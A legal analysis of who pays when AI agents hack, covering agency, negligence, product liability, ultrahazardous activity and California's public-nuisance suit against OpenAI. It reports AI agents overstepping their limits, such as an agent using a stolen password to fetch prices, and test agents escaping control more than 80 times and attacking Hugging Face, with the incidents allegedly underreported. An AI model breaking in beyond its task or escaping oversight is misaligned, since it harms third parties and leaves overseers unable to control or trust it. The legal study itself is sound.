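The Restatement of Agency, a counterpart to the Restatement of Torts, weighs against treating an AI system as a legal agent. Desai (2026) quotes its definition of agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another person will act on her behalf and under her control. According to a comment in the Restatement's 2006 edition, a computer program can't be an agent in this sense and is instead an instrument of the person using it, even if the program malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated. The Ninth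 Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant. The Restatement doesn't bind courts, and it predates programs that can plan a task. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects courts to draw on agency law, also doubts in *Agentic AI Part II* that they will treat AI agents as legal persons, since these agents can't pay damages or appear in court.

The best argument for extending the rule is that a company shouldn't reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software. Suppose a debt collector employs ten clerks, and one of them breaks into a debtor's email to find out where he banks. The collector would probably have to pay, however carefully it had trained her. If it replaces the clerks with agents and one of them does the same thing, the debtor has to prove that the collector was careless. Ayres and Balkin think that using an AI agent instead of a human one should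 not lower a person's duty of care. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would apply the employer's rule by analogy. *Tort Law and AI* (2024) is more cautious. An AI system can't commit a tort, so its operator can't be vicariously liable under existing law, and the chapter therefore proposes a statute for commercial settings.

Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability would help some victims of purely financial loss, but he finds it hard to say when a model has been negligent. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of human doctors, but there is no obvious comparison for a general-purpose agent that burns down a house while managing its heating and locks. This problem matters less in hacking cases, because a break-in resembles an intentional wrong, and Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in treating an agent's conduct as intentional.

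The rule would also require courts to decide what falls within the scope of an agent's employment. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. An employer wouldn't normally be liable for an employee who did that. In case two, the agent used the stolen password to get the prices it had been told to get, so it was probably acting within the scope of its employment.

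It is less clear who the employer would be. The operator chose the agent's tools, but the manager gave it the work. With a temporary worker, courts usually ask who controlled how she did the job. Yao applies a version of this test and compares a user who sets only the goal to someone who hires an independent contractor. A person who hires a contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods, so Yao would usually look to the developer or operator instead. The comparison is reasonable for users, but the victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, whereas the victim of an AI agent can't sue the agent.

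Weil objects, according to Voss, that a model is not an employee, and his phishing example suggests a practical reason. Vicarious liability is supposed to make employers choose and supervise their staff better, but a user may be unable to prevent or even notice what an agent does. Weil would therefore make the developer pay if everyone between the developer and the victim is innocent.

He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would do this. The victim would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) records that a committee held the bill for further study in March 2025. A later version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), protects the developer if the agent performed its task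 badly but did nothing that would be negligent, criminal or an intentional tort if a person did it.

Weil's argument is persuasive when applied to a user who can't see inside the agent, but less so for an operator, which can remove the agent's access to the command line or require approval for logins. The bill would also make the developer's liability depend on whether others were at fault. If the operator in case two should have foreseen the break-in, the supplier couldn't use the new claim against the developer, even if the operator was bankrupt.

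### Negligent entrustment

A victim may be able to avoid the question of whether software can be an employee by suing for negligent entrustment. Under this doctrine, a person is liable for giving a dangerous thing to someone she knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The lender is liable for her own carelessness in handing over the keys, so it doesn't matter that the friend isn't her employee.

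In case one, the operator supplied a hacking-capable agent to the shop owner but had no reason to suspect him. Suppose instead that a week earlier he had asked its support desk how to get into a competitor's server, and the operator had read the message and left his account open. The operator would then be in much the same position as the store that sold a rifle to a drunk man in *Kitchen v. K-Mart*. But negligent entrustment traditionally concerns physical harm, so the rival's claim might still fail because its losses were financial.

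The doctrine fits case two poorly, since the manager wasn't an obviously dangerous person to trust with an agent. The supplier's complaint is that the operator trusted the agent with too much. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest borrowing two other rules from employment law. Negligent selection covers an employer who hires someone without proper checks, and negligent supervision covers one who fails to keep a reasonable watch on an employee. An operator might be liable for choosing a model that was known to ignore its limits, or for letting the model choose other agents without anyone checking them. Both claims depend on the operator's own carelessness, so a court could probably reach the same result through ordinary negligence without deciding whether an agent resembles an employee.

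### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, so it covers all three parties in case one.

The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers have tried to use this as a defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with it. Its example of a failed attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

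Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that California's AB 316 would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allows (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). Under the final text, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences and show that someone else was at fault. The victim still has to prove every element of the claim.

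AB 316 therefore bars the operator in case two from arguing that it isn't responsible because the agent was the one that broke in. The operator can still argue that no reasonable operator would have expected an agent collecting prices to look for stolen passwords, although the incidents of 2026 have weakened that argument. AB 316 also doesn't remove the economic loss rule, so it may have little effect on many hacking claims.

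### Dividing a loss of $1,000,000

If several parties are liable for the same loss, a jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. Suppose the rival in case one loses $1,000,000 and overcomes the economic loss rule. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the shop owner, 25% to the developer and 15% to the operator. The shop owner is insolvent and can't pay anything.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The rival collects $250,000 from the developer and $150,000 from the operator, a total of $400,000, and bears the other $600,000 itself.

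Under joint and several liability, the rival can collect the full $1,000,000 from either solvent party. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that the party who pays can then demand contribution from the others according to their fault. Since the shop owner can't contribute, the developer and the operator divide his share 25 to 15. The developer therefore bears 25/40 of the whole loss, or $625,000, and the operator bears the remaining $375,000. If the rival collected everything from the operator, the operator would have to recover $625,000 from the developer.

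Many states combine the two rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as the cost of an investigation, but not to pain and suffering. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant with more than 50% of the fault. In this example, that defendant would be the insolvent shop owner, so the rival would probably still collect only $400,000.

The Restatement of Torts makes a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against someone else's intentional wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share of the losses as well as its own. It does so because several liability would otherwise make many duties to prevent crime almost worthless. In a case like *Kline*, where an intruder attacked a tenant after the landlord let security lapse, a jury might put 95% of the fault on the intruder. Without the rule, the tenant would collect only 5% of her losses from the landlord.

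If a court applied this rule in case one, the developer could owe up to 85% of the loss ($850,000) and the operator up to 75% ($750,000), though the rival could collect no more than $1,000,000 in total. If the two companies then split the shop owner's share in proportion to their own fault, they would again bear $625,000 and $375,000. The rule applies only if the companies had a duty to guard against this kind of wrong, and not every state follows it. It wouldn't help in case two, where nobody intended a break-in.

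| Rule | Rival collects | Developer bears | Operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $625,000 | $375,000 |
| Several liability with the intentional-wrong rule | $1,000,000 | $625,000 | $375,000 |

The choice of rule matters most when the user is poor and the loss is large, which may be common if agents let people with little skill or money attack big companies. Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the full loss from the operator, which can be hard on a small operator with 15% of the fault. Under several liability, the operator pays only its share, and the victim is left with most of a loss it did nothing to cause.

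The defendants might argue that the rival was partly at fault, because the agent got in through a flaw the rival hadn't patched. In most states, a jury can reduce a victim's damages if the victim was also careless. If the jury assigned 20% of the fault to the rival, the rival could recover at most $800,000 from the two companies.

### Moving the loss by contract

Developers, operators and users usually have contracts with one another. Gabison and Xian explain that AI providers don't want to accept risks they can't measure, since they can't anticipate how customers will use their systems. A provider can use its terms of service to forbid hacking, limit its liability to the customer and require the customer to indemnify it.

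Suppose the operator in case one had promised to cover any claim against the developer arising from its customers' conduct. Under joint and several liability, the operator would bear the whole $1,000,000 instead of $375,000. The rival never agreed to this contract, so it can still collect the full amount from the developer. If the operator had only $500,000, the developer would recover that much and bear the rest. The shop owner may in turn have promised to indemnify the operator, but the operator cannot collect from him if he is insolvent.

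A cap on liability can make the operator's loss depend on whether the rival collects from it or from the developer. Suppose there is no indemnity, but the developer's terms limit what it owes the operator to $20,000. If the rival collects the full $1,000,000 from the operator, the developer will argue that the cap also covers contribution. If the developer is right, the operator gets back $20,000 instead of $625,000. If the rival collects from the developer instead, the cap doesn't matter, and the developer bears its usual $625,000. The rival's choice could therefore cost the operator $605,000, even though the rival receives the same amount either way.

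Courts often require very clear wording before they let a company use an indemnity clause to pass on the cost of its own negligence, and they may refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing. A developer that wants reliable protection can require operators to carry insurance, but it has to check that the policy covers break-ins by an AI agent.

In case three, the developer is also the operator and the user, so it has nobody to share the loss with unless another company helped set up the test, as one did for Anthropic. Their contract might then determine which of them ultimately pays, but the software firm whose server the agent entered could still sue both.

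## Liability without proof of negligence: defective products, dangerous activities and public nuisance

A victim of a break-in by an agent may be unable to prove that anyone was careless, since most of the evidence is in the developer's records. Three older theories let a plaintiff win without that proof. Under product liability, the plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. If a court considers an activity abnormally dangerous, whoever carries it on is liable for the harm however careful they were, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a defect. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, and a state can ask a court to stop one even if the state itself has suffered no loss. Judges applying these theories often consider the defendant's precautions anyway.

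### Defects in design and warnings

In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. She won on negligence, but Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were careful, because an injured person can hardly know what went wrong in someone else's factory. The court adopted his view in 1963, and most states followed.

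The weak bottle had a manufacturing defect, which the other bottles did not share. Someone harmed by an AI model would more likely allege a design defect, which affects every copy. In many states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a model with a better filter, would have reduced the risk. That is very close to Learned Hand's test for negligence. California's rule, from *Barker v. Lull* (1978), is more generous to plaintiffs. A plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

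A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn users of a danger that it knew about or could have discovered.

### Is a model a product?

These rules developed around physical goods, while suppliers of services are normally liable only for negligence. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a good or a service.

A federal trial court in Florida was the first court to rule on an AI model. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the chats. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case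 and four related ones, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists strict liability for design defect and for failure to warn separately from negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit brought by a third party, the target of a man whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. Congress could also settle the matter through the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability.

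Conway's distinction between design and ideas should cause less trouble in a hacking case than in a chatbot case, because a command that copies a customer database affects a computer whether or not anyone reads the command.

### Why a hacked stranger fits poorly

A victim need not have bought the defective product to sue in strict product liability. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court allowed such claims by bystanders after a car with a faulty drive shaft hit another vehicle. But those bystanders had physical injuries. The economic loss rule applies to strict product liability as it does to negligence, so a company whose files an agent merely copied is no better off suing under strict liability.

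The rival may also have difficulty proving that the model was defective. In case one, the agent did exactly what the furniture shop owner asked. When a criminal fires a gun, courts have generally refused to call the gun defective, because it worked as its maker intended. The rival could argue that a model without an adequate misuse filter has a defective design, but the court would then have to weigh the filter's benefits against the burden on honest security testers. A warning that the agent could hack would not have helped, because the shop owner wanted an agent that could.

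Case two is better for the plaintiff on this point, because few people who ask an agent for a price list expect it to log in with a stolen password. A warning that it might do so could have led the purchasing manager to restrict the agent. But the supplier's loss is still financial.

In case three, the developer had not sold the model or given it to anyone. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability doesn't cover internal use of a model, theft of its weights or many open-source releases. He also worries that the doctrine leads jurors to focus on the finished product when the fault may lie in the developer's procedures. The model in case three might have been suitable for an isolated network. The developer went wrong by leaving the connection open with nobody watching.

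### The EU's new directive

American courts have left open whether software is a product, but the European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly makes it one, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985.

Only natural persons can claim for their own injuries. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Financial loss or an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself.

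The companies broken into in the three cases therefore cannot claim. The 40,000 customers in case one are natural persons, but the agent copied their details without destroying anything. The directive would be much more useful to someone if an agent wiped the only copy of her family photographs from her home computer.

She would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refused. It would also presume a defect if the product had obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use, a rule similar to the one Ramakrishnan proposes for malfunctions in negligence cases. That presumption would help her if the agent had been tidying her files at her request, but probably not if a hacker had told it to delete them.

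Article 13 prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability because a third party helped cause the damage. If a thief gets in through a security flaw in a smart lock, the lock's maker still owes the victim full compensation for any loss the directive covers. But a model that a hacker uses is more like the thief's crowbar than the faulty lock. Article 13 doesn't settle whether a model is defective if it obeys a criminal, so the victim would have to establish that first.

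The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption might cover ARTEX's creator, who published his framework on GitHub, if he wasn't using it to promote a business. A company that publishes model weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service has a weaker claim to the exemption. A business that builds free software into a product it sells is responsible for defects in that software.

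The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by December 9, 2026. A victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. If her country is late, she must sue under its existing law, though judges must interpret that law to match the directive as far as they can. The result may vary by country because the directive lets states limit one important defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Britain is no longer bound by EU law and still applies its 1987 act, which does not clearly cover software supplied without a physical product.

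### When is an activity abnormally dangerous?

Some activities remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. A blasting company has to pay for a neighbour's broken roof even if it took every precaution.

The second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for judges to weigh. The table applies them to testing models that can hack.

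| Factor | Testing a hacking-capable model |
|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | The risk of intrusion is real, but the known losses are mostly financial |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Limited in the known incidents, but potentially severe in a hospital |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Doubtful if the developer can disconnect the test from the internet |
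| The activity is not in common usage | True of the strongest unreleased models, less so of ordinary security agents |
| The place is unsuitable | A connected network is much less suitable than an isolated one |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Doubtful, because tests can reveal a danger before release |

The third Restatement's shorter test requires that the activity be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone uses reasonable care, so testing that threatens only data and money would not qualify. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, concedes that the doctrine has traditionally concerned physical harm, but thinks courts could extend it to hacking.

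Porcaro calls OpenAI's July test a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity because the company ran an advanced model with few safeguards. I think those facts point the other way. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. The developer in case three could likewise have prevented the break-in by closing the connection. Strong evidence of negligence would therefore weaken the software firm's argument that care would have been useless.

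The argument for strict liability would be stronger if a model escaped from a test that competent engineers had isolated and monitored. Porcaro argues more broadly that safeguards on such models will always be imperfect. Holding the hosting company and the user strictly liable would also spare juries from deciding what counts as good model design.

This theory suits tests better than sales. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court held that selling handguns was not an ultrahazardous activity under Louisiana law, because the shooter, not the seller, had used the gun. The developer in case one could likewise argue that the shop owner used the model, although the developer's own computers were running it during the attack.

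### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil's proposed Rhode Island statute would make developers pay when everyone else is innocent. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues more broadly that courts or legislatures should treat building and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence law, a developer that adopts every known precaution pays nothing for harm caused by the remaining risks, so it has little financial reason to delay a release or look for better precautions. Strict liability would make it pay for that harm too.

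But a developer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so Weil would also allow large punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage, and the evidence suggests that one in 10,000 such incidents would cause an uncollectable loss of $1 trillion. The expected uncollectable loss is $100 million per incident, and Weil would add roughly that amount to the award. This might conflict with the constitutional limits on punitive damages. The punitive award would be about 100 times the compensation, while the judge in *NSO Group* allowed only nine times.

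Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance in proportion to the harm their models could do. Victims would have a better chance of collecting damages, and developers couldn't deploy a model that no insurer would cover. But insurers have little data for pricing a rare catastrophe, so they might charge much too little or refuse to cover fairly safe models.

Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability takes account of the harm a model does to other people but not the good it does them. Suppose a programme dramatically speeds up emailing, and a criminal uses it to send malware to far more people than he could otherwise have reached. Under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, the developer would pay simply because it had released a useful product. The rule would burden general-purpose models most, because they have so many possible misuses.

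Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 million, benefit other people by $100 million and, despite reasonable safeguards, cause $30 million of harm through misuse. Society would be $80 million better off. But under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model to itself. Defenders might then go without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

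But the result changes if the benefit to others is only $5 million. The total benefit is then $15 million, half the harm, and a developer liable only for negligence would still profit from releasing the model unless a court found the release itself careless. The disagreement is therefore partly over facts that nobody has measured well. Ramakrishnan's objection is also much stronger for misuse, as in case one, than for an agent that breaks in on its own. Weil's Rhode Island bill would not cover case one anyway, because the shop owner intended the break-in.

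### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

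The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it was breaking its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. This part of the case doesn't require OpenAI to have owed Hugging Face a duty. A public prosecutor can win by showing that the company's statements were likely to deceive people, even if nobody at OpenAI meant to.

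The second claim is public nuisance. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the theory is that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's experiments.

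The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Many of the more than 80 incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company, but the complaint mentions attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases with health information. Bonta accuses OpenAI of responding to subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, which would make it hard for the state to tell how serious the other incidents were.

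California is asking the court to order an end to the practices and the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, largely by counting individual marketing materials for its pelvic mesh products as violations. The penalties California seeks would not compensate Hugging Face.

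OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes his complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak legal defence, since a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to other polluters. OpenAI might still benefit from arguing that its precautions were normal for the industry. It would need a different answer to the claim that it misled the public.

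Other states have been investigating too. In August 2026, a coalition of 15 told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on August 24 under consumer protection law, including the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware has also subpoenaed the company, a year after approving its conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

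Florida had brought a similar combination of claims before the intrusion. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit over ChatGPT that includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. That case concerns what a released chatbot told its users, so even a ruling for Florida might not help a court much in a case about an internal hacking test.

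### Lessons from guns, opioids and lead paint

Governments have often sued companies for public nuisance over products that contributed to a widespread harm, with mixed results. In 2003 Indiana's Supreme Court let the city of Gary go ahead with a claim against gun makers and dealers. Illinois's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004) because it was reluctant to recognise a public right to be free from the threat that other people might misuse a lawful product. In 2005 Congress passed the statute that protects gun makers from most such suits.

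Opioid cases produced settlements worth more than $50 billion, but governments did less well when courts ruled on their public nuisance claims. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because the company had no control over its drugs after selling them. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that a state statute barred the kind of nuisance claim behind a $650 million judgment against three pharmacy chains. But a federal judge in San Francisco held Walgreens liable in 2022 for filling suspicious prescriptions, and the company later settled for $230 million.

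California's courts have been more receptive than most to public nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

Bonta's case avoids the greatest weakness of the gun and opioid suits, which is that the manufacturers no longer controlled their goods when the harm occurred. OpenAI had not sold its agents to anyone and was running them in its own test when they attacked Hugging Face, which looks more like a factory polluting a river. A nuisance claim over case one would be much weaker because a customer ordered the break-in, although the developer of a hosted model keeps more control than a gun maker does.

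The public right that OpenAI interfered with is harder to identify. Hugging Face has a private right to keep intruders out of its servers, and adding up many such private rights doesn't necessarily create a public one. California can reply that hospitals, banks and government offices share the internet, so one uncontrolled test endangers all of them. That argument would be stronger if an agent had disabled a public service. OpenAI could also argue that it has already ended any nuisance by isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely. The state would answer that it can't check this while the company withholds details of past incidents.

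### Suits against makers of hacking tools

The best-known civil suits against makers of hacking tools have relied on other laws. WhatsApp won against NSO under the hacking statutes and for breach of contract. Apple's 2021 suit against NSO included a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is also using. A judge let the case go ahead in January 2024, but Apple dropped it that September, before trial.

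The closest precedent for the states' consumer protection theory is probably the Federal Trade Commission's 2008 suit against CyberSpy Software, which sold a program called RemoteSpy that secretly recorded keystrokes. The FTC alleged that the sales were an unfair business practice, a claim that did not require proof that CyberSpy shared its customers' criminal intent. In a 2010 settlement, the company agreed to stop promoting the program for secret installation. But the FTC had unusually good evidence, because CyberSpy had taught its customers to disguise RemoteSpy as an email attachment, such as a photograph. A regulator would have much less evidence against the maker of an exploit framework who sells it for authorized tests.
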